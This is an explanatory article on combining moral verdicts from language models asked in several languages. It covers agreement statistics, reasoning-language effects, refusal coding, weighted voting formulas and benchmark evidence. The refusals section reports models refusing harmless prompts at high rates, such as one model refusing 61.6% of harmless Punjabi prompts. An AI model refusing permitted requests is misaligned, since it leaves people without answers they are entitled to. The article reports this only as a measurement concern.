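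Asking for a written reason before the verdict improves agreement between models, but it doesn't remove the language problem. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, had six low-cost models from three companies judge whether helpers in support conversations had followed certain rules, with the rules and instructions in either Korean or English. This is a grading task, and the researchers had no human labels, so they could measure agreement but not accuracy.

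Agreement between models from different companies using the same language was measured with Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters and corrects for chance much as Fleiss' kappa does. Without a written reason, agreement was 0.55 for the Korean rules and 0.71 for the English ones. When the models gave a reason before the verdict, it rose to 0.64 and 0.78, so the gap between the languages narrowed only from 0.16 to 0.14. These figures do not measure how well Korean verdicts matched English ones.

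Negated rules were a large part of the problem. On short test conversations that Han and Kim constructed, agreement under Korean rules was 0.83 when they were affirmative but 0.51 when the same requirements were phrased negatively. In English, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.78. One Korean rule required the counsellor not to finish the last turn without summarizing. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that the counsellor had summarized the conversation, but recorded a violation. Finding this error requires checking the reason and verdict together.

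The Korean wording may partly explain the gap between Korean and English, because Claude drafted all the rules and no person reviewed them before the experiment. Two of the six judges were also Claude models, but the gap was larger without them in the main comparison. Stating both options affirmatively and comparing each reason with its verdict would be sensible in a multilingual vote on moral questions.

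### The language of the reasoning

An operator can translate a question and still let the model reason in English. Li and colleagues tested whether the language of the reasoning affects the verdict. In their paternity-test dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict he has dated for six months, unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. When the question was in one language and the reasoning in the other, the verdict matched the language of the reasoning.

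They tested all four combinations with nine models. The dilemmas were 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly and 1,048 scenarios adapted from CMoralEval. To set the reasoning language, they told the model that it was a native speaker who thought exclusively in English or Chinese. This controls the model's written reasoning, not its internal computation.

On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of "acted wrongly" verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the question language shifted it by 3.5. This ratio of about 2 to 1 was similar on the Chinese dilemmas and when the researchers repeated the Reddit test with Google Translate. It was smaller, about 1.5 to 1, in the six models that reliably followed the instruction to reason in English about Chinese questions.

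The two-to-one ratio applies to overall rates, not to the chance that a particular verdict changes. Averaged over the nine models, changing only the question language flipped 18% of the Reddit verdicts, as did changing only the reasoning language. Changing both flipped 21%. Flips caused by the question language went in both directions and largely cancelled out in the overall rate, while about two thirds of those caused by the reasoning language turned a harsher verdict in English into a more lenient one in Chinese.

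Translating only the question therefore keeps most of the variation in individual verdicts, but less than the number of languages suggests. Every verdict still reflects how strict the model is when it reasons in English, and if that is too harsh or too lenient, adding more question languages is unlikely to correct it. Li and colleagues tested only English and Chinese, so the size of this effect with more languages is unknown.

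The model may also reason in a different language from the one the operator chose. Gemini-2.5-Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when explicitly instructed to, and the Chinese model Ernie often failed to reason in English. An operator who asks a question in seven languages therefore can't assume that the model reasons in all seven.

Changing the reasoning language can also change the standard that the model applies. In one Reddit post, a woman asked her sister and brother-in-law, who were staying with her after losing their home to medical debts, to stop showering together. The model's English verdict was that she was in the wrong. Its Chinese verdict was in her favor, partly on the grounds that shared bathing can be awkward "in Chinese family culture", although the post didn't mention a Chinese family. The two verdicts therefore answered slightly different questions, and a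 majority vote would combine them without showing the difference.

Naming the country or the relevant standard in the question should help, but it may not be enough. In a small trial with 30 stories and three models, Li and colleagues asked the models to apply the same moral standards in their Chinese answers as in English. This reduced flips by only 12 to 33%.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

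Some replies contain no verdict. The model may refuse to answer, set out both sides without choosing, or return text that the program can't read. These cases need separate codes because a reply such as "It depends on whether he promised" gives a view about the case, unlike a refusal such as "I can't discuss this." A reply cut off at the length limit doesn't reveal the model's judgment, but a second request may produce a verdict. In Han and Kim's study, nearly all the missing verdicts came from one additional reference model, mostly because its replies had reached the length limit.

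Li and colleagues excluded refusals and other invalid replies, which removed up to 10% of the Reddit verdicts in some conditions. Huang and colleagues coded replies that took no position, including refusals, separately from those that took both sides or added conditions, and left both groups out of their scores. These exclusions are reasonable for studying judgments, but they could make a model look more decisive than it is if the excluded replies are mostly about hard cases.

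Refusal rates also probably differ between languages. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of safety in South Asian languages, one small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless Punjabi prompts, while some other models refused about 22 to 33% of harmless prompts in most languages. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that refusals of Swiss ballot questions depended on language and context. A program that records every reply without a "yes" as "not wrong" would make these differences look like moral disagreement.

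The answer format affects how many verdicts are missing. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that several older models refused more often when the prompt didn't insist on a choice. Llama3-8B, for instance, refused about 55% of the time when asked to judge offensiveness with such a prompt. In Huang and colleagues' study, 85% of free-sentence answers gave a clear verdict, compared with 99% of letter choices. Forcing a choice produces more verdicts, but some of the extra ones may come from a model that would otherwise have answered that the case was unclear. Offering "can't decide" as an option lets the model give that answer without refusing.

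Published refusal rates are hard to compare unless the researchers say what they counted. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested each model on 38 topics with three simulated users. Llama 4 Maverick refused all three users on 7.9% of topics, but it refused in 29.8% of individual conversations. For a multilingual vote, the useful figure is the share of requests refused in each language.

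### A protocol for collecting verdicts

1. Turn the source question into two affirmative statements, such as "What Finn did was wrong" and "What Finn did was acceptable". Name the country, legal system or moral standard if the answer depends on it.
2. Use equivalent statements in every language, and have a native speaker check them along with the instructions.
3. Label the statements with arbitrary letters. Ask with the statements in both orders and with each of the two terms in the question, which makes four requests per language. Vary which letter goes with which statement.
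4. Choose the reasoning language deliberately. Ask for a short reason followed by a letter, and record the language in which the model actually wrote its reason.
5. Convert the letter into a verdict automatically, then check that the reason supports it. Send conflicts to a person who reads the language.
6. Use separate codes for each of the two verdicts, "undecided", "refused" and "unreadable". Retry an unreadable reply once, and never convert a refusal into a verdict.
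7. Keep all the replies, including the refusals, so that the counting rule can treat them consistently.

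## Counting and weighting the verdicts

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to keep the most common one, a rule that comes from the single-language vote. *Cross-lingual Prompting* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule across languages and called the method cross-lingual self-consistent prompting.

The procedure uses two prompts for each language. The first gives the model the question in its original language and tells it to work through the task step by step in a target language, such as German. The second tells it to solve the problem in that language and end with an answer in a fixed format. The operator repeats both prompts with other target languages and keeps the most frequent answer. Nobody translates the question beforehand, so only the language in which the model works varies. Li and colleagues found that this language can itself change a moral verdict.

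Qin and colleagues tested the vote with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On school mathematics problems in ten languages, the vote raised average accuracy from 70.6% with the two prompts alone to 76.7%. It also beat a single-language vote by about 4.5 percentage points. On XCOPA, a commonsense test in eleven languages, accuracy rose from 85.3% to 92.7%. XCOPA is closer in form to a moral question with two verdicts, because the model chooses between two possible causes or effects and wrong answers can't be split among several options. But the comparison on that test doesn't include a single-language vote, so some of the gain may come from asking several times.

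### The counting procedure

Let vᵢ be the verdict in language i. The number of votes for an option a is

N(a) = Σᵢ 1[vᵢ = a]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The multilingual vote returns the option with the largest N(a). A weighted vote gives each language a weight wᵢ and returns the option with the largest

W(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ 1[vᵢ = a]

(The formula that Qin and colleagues print also sums over the possible answers. Read literally, that gives the same total whichever answer is chosen, but their text makes clear that they mean the count above.)

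In practice, the procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the language set, the weights, the threshold and the treatment of ties before collecting any verdicts. Someone who sets them afterwards can often get the answer they prefer.
2. Reduce the replies in each language to one verdict. If there are four replies, take the verdict that most of them give. If two verdicts are level, record that the language has no verdict.
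3. Set aside the languages with no verdict, including those where the model refused or its replies were unreadable, but keep a record of how many there are. "Undecided" remains in the count.
4. Add up the weights of the languages behind each option. In an unweighted vote, every weight is 1.
5. Divide the largest total by the total weight of the whole language set. Return the leading option if its share is above the threshold, and "no settled answer" if it isn't.
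6. Give the counts along with the result, for example "wrong, by five languages to two".

The second step gives each language one vote. If a program instead pooled all 28 replies from seven languages, a language in which the model refused twice would have half as much influence as the others.

### Ties and missing verdicts

A vote across an even number of languages can tie. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time in each of four languages, and its errors are independent across languages. On a two-option question, the vote will tie about 21% of the time. If a coin toss settles the ties, the four languages together will be right 84.4% of the time, the same as with three. The fourth language requires another query without improving accuracy. An odd number of languages prevents ties between two options, but only if every language returns a verdict.

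*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) studies votes among different models on mathematics and science problems, and its formula breaks ties arbitrarily. This does little harm there, because the formula describes an unlimited number of answers and exact ties are rare. With four or six languages, ties are common, and breaking them at random would make the verdict change from one run to the next.

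Another way to break a tie is to use the verdict from the asker's language, but then Spanish and English speakers could get different verdicts on the same question. Giving one fixed language the casting vote avoids this but favours whatever leaning the model has in that language. For moral questions, "no settled answer" seems the best default, since a tie is a sign that the model's verdict depends on the language.

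When verdicts are missing, a majority can be counted over the whole language set or over only the verdicts received. Suppose the model answers "wrong" in three of seven languages, answers "not wrong" in two and refuses in the other two. "Wrong" has 60% of the verdicts but only 43% of the language set. The procedure above uses the whole set, so with a threshold of one half it returns "no settled answer". This is cautious, but the two missing verdicts could have given "not wrong" a majority of four to three. Dividing by the verdicts received would produce more answers, but some would depend on which languages the model refused in.

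A program should also never count a refusal as one of the verdicts. Komiyama and colleagues include failures to give a valid answer among the possible answers and always mark them as incorrect, which works for scoring a mathematics test. In a vote on a moral question, however, if three languages refused, two answered "wrong" and two answered "not wrong", refusal would win even though four of the seven languages returned a verdict.

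### More than two options

With three or more options, the leading one may have less than half of the votes. Suppose the options are "acceptable", "slightly wrong" and "seriously wrong", and the answers in seven languages split three, two and two. "Acceptable" has the most votes, even though four of the seven answers rate the act as wrong.

The operator can avoid this by holding two votes. The first is on whether the act was wrong, and "wrong" wins four to three. The second, among the four languages in that majority, is on how wrong it was, and here it ties. Alternatively, the operator can order the verdicts from mildest to most severe and take the middle one, which is "slightly wrong". This only works if the options have a natural order. "Can't decide" has no place on a scale from acceptable to seriously wrong, because it may mean that facts are missing rather than that the act was moderately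 bad.

### Five independent voters and a higher threshold

The argument for majority voting is strongest when the voters are independent. If five voters each have a 75% chance of being right on a two-option question, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10(0.75)³(0.25)² + 5(0.75)⁴(0.25) + (0.75)⁵ ≈ 0.896

or 89.6%. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. One model's languages fall short of this ideal because the same network produces every verdict, and whatever it has failed to learn about a moral problem may mislead it in all of them. The versions also share one source text and any ambiguity in it.

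A higher threshold makes verdicts more reliable but leaves more questions unanswered. If at least four of the five voters must agree, they return the right verdict 63.3% of the time, the wrong one 1.6% and "no settled answer" 35.2%. When they do return a verdict, it is right 97.6% of the time. With seven languages, a two-thirds threshold requires five votes.

These figures also assume that the languages' errors are independent. A threshold screens out questions on which the languages disagree, but even a threshold of 100% can't detect an error they share, such as one caused by the preference for "no" that Huang and colleagues found.

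An operator who collects answers in one language at a time can stop once the remaining languages can't change the result. Komiyama and colleagues use a statistical version of this idea. Their program keeps requesting answers until the evidence for the leading answer is strong enough. In their illustration, three matching answers are enough for one problem, while another needs more.

### Weights from measured accuracy

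If the model is more accurate in some languages than in others, it makes sense to count those languages for more. The most principled source of weights is a sample of questions with reference labels. The operator measures the accuracy p in each language and sets

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is the logarithm of the odds that the verdict in that language is right. A language with 90% accuracy gives nine right verdicts for each wrong one, so its verdict multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by nine. If the errors are independent, the odds from several languages multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The formula also assumes that both answers were equally likely to begin with and that the model is as accurate on wrong acts as on acceptable ones.

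For example, suppose four languages have the following accuracies, which are published benchmark scores and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Language | Accuracy | Verdict | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | wrong | 3.32 |
| Russian | 91.7% | wrong | 2.40 |
| Chinese | 88.1% | not wrong | 2.00 |
| Vietnamese | 86.7% | not wrong | 1.87 |

An unweighted vote is tied two to two. The weighted vote returns "wrong" by 5.72 to 3.88. The difference of 1.84 corresponds to odds of about 6.3 to 1, so under these assumptions "wrong" has an 86% chance of being the correct answer.

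With these four languages, the weighted vote gives the same results as an unweighted vote in which English breaks ties, because any three languages outweigh the fourth and the side that includes English wins every two-two split. Weights proportional to plain accuracy would also give these results.

Independence between the votes matters more. Suppose the model reaches its Russian verdict in the same way as its English one, but occasionally makes an extra mistake in Russian. The Russian vote then adds no evidence beyond the English vote. Without the Russian vote, the totals are 3.32 for "wrong" and 3.88 for "not wrong", so the result changes to "not wrong".

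### How accuracy weights go wrong

Log-odds weights can give one language most of the voting power. If English is 99% accurate, its weight is 4.60, while a language that is 70% accurate has a weight of 0.85, so English would outvote five such languages combined. That may be the right result if the accuracy figures are correct, but the operator is paying to run six languages when English nearly always decides the answer.

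GPT-4's scores on Agarwal and colleagues' stated-policy task give a less extreme case. If we treat the scores as accuracies on two-option questions, English gets 26% of the total weight. English, Spanish and Russian together get 64%, so when those three agree, the verdicts in Arabic, Swahili, Chinese and Hindi cannot change the result.

Small samples make the problem worse. If a model gets 48 of 50 labelled questions right in one language, the weight is 3.18. With 49 right it rises to 3.89, and with all 50 right it is infinite, so that language's answer would always win. A common remedy is to add one to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers before calculating the odds. A perfect score on 50 questions then gives a weight of 3.93, but getting one or two more questions right still changes the weight a lot.

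Accuracy below 50% gives a language a negative weight, so the formula treats a verdict of "wrong" in that language as evidence for "not wrong". This could be correct if the model reliably misreads an instruction in that language, but a small sample could produce the same score by chance. It's safer to set the weight to zero and find out why the accuracy is low.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the model is harsh or lenient. Suppose that in Hindi it condemns 95% of wrong acts but clears only 60% of acceptable ones. A Hindi verdict of "wrong" is then weak evidence, because the model also condemns 40% of acceptable acts. That verdict should get a weight of ln(0.95/0.40), or 0.87, while a Hindi verdict of "not wrong" should get ln(0.60/0.05), or 2.48. An operator with enough labelled questions can use separate weights for the two verdicts.

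In ethics, the weights also depend on who supplied the labels. If English speakers did, the weights will favour the languages in which the model agrees with English speakers. Weighting by accuracy on mathematics avoids this cultural problem, but mathematics is a different skill, and accuracy on it may be a poor guide to moral judgment in the same language.

Komiyama and colleagues search for the set of weights that makes the weighted vote correct on as many labelled problems as possible. This can give some weight to a voter that is weak overall but solves problems the others miss. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one model reached 90.0% and another 73.0% in the limit of many samples, while the weighted combination reached 93.3%.

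The same approach would work for languages, and it would account for some shared errors that log-odds weights ignore. However, the improvement over the better model was only one of the thirty problems in AIME 2025. Many sets of weights can give the same number of correct answers. Komiyama and colleagues choose one well inside the range that works, so that a small change in the voters' answers is less likely to alter the result. A search for weights across seven languages would need enough labelled moral questions to avoid fitting the weights to a few unusual cases.

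### Weights from confidence or agreement

Operators without labelled questions can weight each language's verdict by the model's confidence. To measure confidence, they can ask the model how sure it is, read the probability it assigns to each verdict, or repeat the question and calculate the share of replies that give each verdict. If pᵢ(a) is the share for verdict a in language i, the winner is the verdict with the largest total Σᵢ pᵢ(a).

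Adding up each verdict's share of the replies in each language, instead of counting one verdict per language, can reverse a majority. Suppose the model answers "not wrong" in 17 of 30 replies in each of three languages, and "wrong" in all 30 replies in each of two others. Counting one verdict per language gives "not wrong" by three to two. Adding the shares gives "wrong" by 3.3 to 1.7, because the three "not wrong" languages were almost evenly split.

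This correction seems sensible when the uncertainty reflects a hard question, but it fails when the model is consistently wrong. A model that can't follow the instructions in Hindi may choose the first option every time, and its unanimous replies would get full weight. Shuffling the options exposes that fault, but not a consistent moral error. With stated confidence, the model may also use the scale differently in each language. If it tends to give 90 in English and 70 in Korean for equally reliable verdicts, English will get too much weight.

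A third source of weights is agreement between languages. The operator calculates how often each language's verdict matches the verdicts in the other languages, and gives more weight to languages whose verdicts match more often. This needs no labels, and it should reduce the influence of a language in which the model answers almost at random.

Agreement across languages is only modest evidence of accuracy. To find answers to train models on, *CALM* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) took majority votes over answers in several languages to medical and commonsense questions. The majority answers were only slightly more accurate than those in any single language, and some were wrong.

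Weighting by agreement can also give too little weight to a language that scores well but often disagrees with the others. In Khandelwal and colleagues' study, GPT-4's verdicts in Russian disagreed most with those in other languages, yet Russian had the third-highest score of seven languages on the stated-policy task. Conversely, related languages can get too much weight. If Spanish, French and Italian translations share a mistake, their verdicts will agree with one another, and all three languages will gain weight.

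### Weights chosen by the model

The model can also set the weights. AutoCAP, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues, selects the languages automatically and gives each its own weight. *Less Languages, Less Tokens* (2026) places it among the successors to cross-lingual self-consistent prompting. The appeal is that the weights can change from question to question, so Japanese could count for more when the question is about a Japanese lease.

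In *AdaMCoT*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) reproduced AutoCAP by prompting the model to score each language from 0 to 1. They tested it on a multilingual version of TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions designed to catch common misconceptions. With AutoCAP, accuracy on the English questions fell from 57.2% to 49.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 60.6% to 53.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Results in other languages were uneven. The Llama model gained 23 points in Armenian and lost 17 in Marathi.

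Zheng and colleagues blame unclear instructions about which language to use and noisy voting, especially when most of the reasoning is wrong. Their results don't isolate the effect of the weights, because AutoCAP also chooses the languages and changes how the model reasons. They also used two small models, and AutoCAP is a rival to their own method. Still, a model that can't answer a question correctly may also give too much weight to the wrong languages.

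Some evidence suggests that models can choose languages well when a question is clearly tied to one language. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, used questions about facts with a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested. When the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose one language to reason in, it answered 53.1% correctly. Reasoning in English gave 47.6%, and telling the model to use the language of the article gave 51.0%. A legal question about a named country may also be tied to one language, but a question about whether to break a promise to a friend usually isn't, so the model would have little basis for scoring the languages.

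### Letting the model count

Some systems have the model count the votes. In one method that Diskind and colleagues tested, a final prompt contains the question and all the answers in different languages, with instructions to determine the correct answer by majority vote, explain the reasoning briefly and give a final answer.

Using a model to compare answers makes sense for factual questions. Answers to "Which university did he attend?" may name the same university in Spanish, Japanese and Arabic, with different spellings and levels of detail. A simple program would count these as different answers, but a model can recognize that they match.

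With moral verdicts, the program has already converted every reply to a fixed code such as "wrong" or "not wrong", so no answers need matching, and it will count seven codes without error. A model may miscount, overlook an answer or give too much weight to the first one. It may also choose a verdict on its merits instead of by count, particularly when the prompt asks for the "correct" answer and the majority answer in the same sentence. With two options, any such mistake that changes the result reverses the verdict.

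Language can affect the result again at this stage. Diskind and colleagues wrote the final prompt in the language of the original question. If a moral vote did the same, a Japanese speaker and an English speaker could get different results from the same seven verdicts, because the instructions for counting them would be in different languages.

The size of the counting error is unknown. On general facts, having the model take the majority vote raised accuracy from 54.6% for a direct answer to 72.3%, while oracle accuracy was 86.3%. For facts tied to one language, the three figures were 38.4%, 53.4% and 79.3%. Much of the gap between voting and oracle accuracy would remain even with a perfect count, because the correct answer was sometimes in the minority. Diskind and colleagues therefore tried a second prompt, in which they told the model to consider all the answers, justify its choice and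 remember that the majority might be wrong, because better information might be available in some languages. The second prompt's improvement over a direct answer was slightly smaller than the majority prompt's on general facts (17.4 points instead of 17.6) and slightly larger on facts tied to one language (16.0 instead of 15.3). Both differences are too small to favour either prompt.

For a moral question, the second prompt would have the model read several arguments and make a new judgment in a single language, rather than count votes. The operator would have no count to check the judgment against. If the operator wants a new judgment, it makes sense to have a program count the original verdicts first and to record the model's judgment separately.

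## Effects on accuracy

A search found no studies that test a multilingual vote on moral or legal questions with reference answers. Farid and colleagues gave 13 models the same MoralExceptQA scenarios in six languages, so anyone with the models' verdicts could take a majority vote across languages and compare it with the labels. UniMoral would need translation first, because each language has its own scenarios and a vote needs the same question in every language. For now, the evidence has to come from mathematics, science questions, answer-grading and a legal competition in which the voters were models instead of languages.

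### What the vote has to beat

To be worth using for accuracy, a vote across languages has to beat asking once in the best language. An operator who can translate a question into seven languages can also translate it into only the best one, so beating the average accuracy across the languages, which is fairly easy, is not enough. The vote also has to beat a vote over the same number of answers in a single language, because part of any gain may come from asking more than once.

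Whether voting appears to improve accuracy can depend on what it is compared with. In Farid and colleagues' results on MoralExceptQA, the 13 models averaged 0.72 in English, 0.61 in Spanish and 0.59 in Russian. If these scores were accuracies and the errors in each language were independent, a majority vote among the three languages would be right about 71% of the time. That is well above their average of 64%, but slightly below English alone.

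*Moral Reasoning Across Languages* offers a more favourable case. On one version of ETHICS, the highest accuracies were 96.5% in English, 88.1% in Chinese and 86.7% in Vietnamese. If errors were independent, a majority vote among the three would reach 97.6%. But the vote can correct at most the 3.5% of questions that the English answers get wrong. If the Chinese and Vietnamese answers are both wrong on more than 3.5% of the questions while the English answer is right, the vote does worse than English alone. The Chinese answers are wrong on 11.9% of the questions and the Vietnamese on 13.3%, so a moderate overlap in their errors would be enough to cause this.

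Comparing the vote with the best single language can also understate the vote's relative accuracy. If researchers test eleven languages and then pick the highest score, part of that score is luck. An operator has to choose the language in advance, and English isn't always the best choice.

### Gains in mathematics

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency*, ran the most favourable test. They translated each problem and its instructions, had the model reason step by step several times in each language, then pooled all the answers and kept the most frequent one. They used three small open-weight models, which they expected to have the most trouble with differences between languages.

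The first experiment used two languages, Chinese and English. Its questions came from CMATH, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems, and 
a Google Translate version of them in English. The table compares ten answers in one language with five in each of the two.

| Model | Ten answers in Chinese | Ten answers in English | Five in each | Gain over the better language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 85.8% | 77.3% | 86.8% | 1.0 |
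| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.8% | 87.5% | 90.3% | 2.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 82.7% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 0.8 |

Yu and colleagues highlight gains of 9.5, 6.5 and 6.0 percentage points for these models, measured against the weaker language. For DeepSeek-Math that language was English, in which a single answer was right about half the time, so someone using the model on these problems had no reason to ask only in English. The vote gained between 0.8 and 2.8 points over the better language. That is still a fair result, because both sides of the comparison had ten answers.

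The English results for DeepSeek-Math also show how well voting suits mathematics. Its single answers were right 50 to 55% of the time, but a vote over ten of them reached 77.3%. A rise that large is unlikely on questions with two options, where the wrong answers are all the same and so don't split the vote.

Yu and colleagues then tested Gemma2-9B on the 250 problems of MGSM, which people had translated from English into ten other languages. Using one answer in each of the eleven languages gave 90.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for ten answers in English, the best single language, a difference of seven problems. Their abstract reports larger gains, of 4.1 to 18.5 points, but those figures use the language set that scored best on the same 250 problems, and the 18.5-point gain is over Telugu, the weakest language.

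Changing the program that extracted the answers affected accuracy more than voting across languages did. In an earlier comparison on MGSM, using only Chinese and English, ten English answers from the same model scored 71.6% and ten Chinese answers scored 75.2%. In the eleven-language comparison, English scored 88.0% and Chinese 80.0%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in how they extracted the final answer. That change raised the English score by 16 points and put English ahead of Chinese, while the vote across languages beat English alone by less than three points.

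### Other ways to vary the question

If asking in another language helps because it makes the model approach the problem differently, other changes to the prompt might also help. *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Lai, Zhang and Nissim, 2025) tested this on twelve open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

In one problem, a student called Kimo has three one-hour classes on each of three days a week and two two-hour classes on both Tuesday and Thursday, and the task is to calculate his total class hours over a 16-week semester. In English, Qwen2.5-72B counted Tuesday and Thursday together as four hours and missed one of the three other days, which gave 160 hours. In Bengali it counted each group of days only once and got 112. It reached the correct answer, 272, in the other nine languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The correct answer therefore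 received nine votes, and the two wrong answers received one each.

Besides changing the language, Lai and colleagues tried two changes within English. They put the worked examples in the prompt in eight orders, and they had the model rephrase the question before solving it. The multilingual vote used eight languages and left out Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, in which many models did very badly. In addition to MGSM, they used MATH500, a set of 500 harder competition problems that they translated by machine. The figures below are averages over the twelve models, calculated from the published scores.

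| Method | Answers per question | MGSM | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, asked once | 1 | 88.3% | 50.5% |
| Vote over eight languages | 8 | 89.7% | 56.4% |
| Vote over eight orders of the examples, in English | 8 | 89.5% | 55.9% |
| Vote over five versions of the question, in English | 5 | 91.5% | 56.9% |
| Vote over the five versions and the eight languages | 12 | 92.4% | 60.9% |

The multilingual vote was usually more accurate than a single English answer, which is the easier baseline to beat. On MGSM, the vote did better for nine models, tied for one and did worse for two (Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B). On MATH500, it did better for all twelve, by 1.6 to 12.0 points.

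Multilingual voting did not consistently beat voting over several English answers. With the same number of answers, shuffling the worked examples did about as well as changing the language. Rewording the question did better than changing the language on MGSM for ten of the twelve models, even with five answers instead of eight. When Lai and colleagues compared multilingual voting with repeated sampling in English, multilingual voting did slightly worse for Llama-3.1 but better for Qwen2.5 once there were at least 16 answers.

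Combining new wordings with new languages gave the best average, so the languages seem to add something that rewording doesn't. For an operator who wants only a modest improvement, rewording the question in English is simpler and avoids the translation errors and the differences in yes and no between languages that complicate a multilingual vote. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods on moral questions. Rewording a moral question is also riskier than rewording an arithmetic problem, because a small change of emphasis can make an act sound worse.

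Training experiments give some indirect support to using English alone when it is by far the model's strongest language. Elhady and colleagues trained models to match their own most common answers, either in English or across all the languages. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, whose English was far ahead of its other languages, scored 61.0% on MGSM when trained on the English answers and 59.6% when trained on the pooled answers. A smaller model with weaker English did slightly better with the pooled answers.

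### Oracle accuracy and its limits

Some researchers argue that using many languages could raise accuracy much more than voting does. Their evidence is oracle accuracy, which counts a question as correct if at least one of the collected answers is right. In *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured it on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions that people had translated into 16 other languages. The table compares four English answers with one answer in each of four randomly chosen languages.

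| Model | Oracle, English | Oracle, four languages | Vote, English | Vote, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9% | 70.0% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4% | 70.2% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.3% | 75.5% | 62.9% | 60.0% |

For all three models, using several languages raised oracle accuracy but lowered the accuracy of the vote. Gao and colleagues explain that the extra right answers often come from only a few languages, on questions where most of the languages are wrong. Such a question counts as a success for the oracle, but the majority answer is wrong. With a well-chosen set of languages, the multilingual vote came close to the English one or beat it, but a random set did worse.

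With all 17 languages, oracle accuracy rose to about 90%, from about 45% for a single answer. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign of large untapped potential, but random guessing among four options would find the right one at least once in four tries 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), and at least once in 17 tries more than 99% of the time. An oracle score of 70% or 90% is therefore weak evidence on its own. The comparison with English is better evidence because both conditions had the same number of tries, though the multilingual answers could score higher just because they vary more.

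The problem is worse with two options, since when two languages disagree, one of them must be right. Suppose a model judges moral questions in English with 60% accuracy and gives the same answer every time, so its oracle accuracy in English is also 60%. Suppose it also answers in two languages it can't read, guessing at random. Oracle accuracy rises to 90%, even though the guesses contain no information about the questions, because all three verdicts are wrong only when English is wrong (40%) and both guesses are too (25% of those cases). The accuracy of a majority vote among the three falls to 55%.

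*When Languages Disagree* relies on this kind of evidence for yes-or-no judgments. Oracle accuracy kept rising as the researchers added languages, while repeated sampling in one language soon stopped helping. They conclude that the languages contain complementary signals of correctness. That may be true, but the coin-tossing example would produce the same pattern. Showing that the disagreements are useful requires a method that picks the right side more often than chance.

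Asking a model to choose among its own answers has not worked well so far. Gao and colleagues had each model compare its answers in pairs and keep the one that won most often. With answers in four languages, accuracy was 48.0% for Qwen2.5-72B, 39.3% for Llama-3.1-70B and 60.7% for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, all lower than with a simple vote over the same answers. The models seemed to choose partly by language. Qwen picked its English answer on 42% of the questions where that answer was right and 39% of those where it was wrong. It picked its Thai answer on 7% and 6%, respectively.

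### Votes on yes-or-no judgments

The experiments in *When Languages Disagree* are closer to moral questions in form, because the model must label a proposed answer to a question as correct or incorrect. For example, a boy put a toy in a bag and the bag ripped because "it" was too flimsy. The question is what "it" means, and the proposed answer is the toy. The researchers paired each question at random with a right or a wrong answer, with equal probability, so guessing should score about 50%.

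The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Qwen-2.5-7B, the researchers' main model. In the fourth column of scores, the model reconsidered its judgment using only one language. SEMJ (Self-Evolving Multilingual Judge) is the researchers' own method.

| Test set (items per language) | Base judge | Multilingual vote | Single-language vote | Reconsidering in one language | SEMJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
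| XCOPA, causes and effects (200) | 58.6 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Wino-X, ambiguous references (84) | 67.0 | 50.4 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Wino-X-Mt, translations (113) | 49.0 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| XStoryCloze, story endings (360) | 74.5 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 78.8 |
| Belebele, reading (135) | 62.5 | 63.7 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| MMLU-ProX, knowledge (1,764) | 56.2 | 57.1 | 56.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

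On XCOPA and Wino-X, the multilingual vote fell to the level of guessing, although single verdicts did clearly better. On Wino-X-Mt, every method was close to guessing, so the small gain there isn't meaningful. The vote gained about a point on the other three sets, which is about three stories on XStoryCloze, one or two questions on Belebele and 17 questions on MMLU-ProX. The base scores appear to be averages over the languages, so these gains don't show that the vote beats the best single language.

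Qin and colleagues' majority vote scored much higher on XCOPA, but they used GPT-3.5 and asked it to choose between two possible causes or effects. Here, a much smaller model was given only one and had to accept or reject it.

### Why the vote might have failed

A majority vote can be less accurate than the average language if the languages tend to be wrong on the same questions. XCOPA has 200 questions in 11 languages. Suppose a model is right in ten languages on 98 of the questions and in only three languages on the other 102. Its average accuracy across languages is 58.5%, but the vote is right on only 49% of the questions, because the three correct answers are outvoted on each of the other 102.

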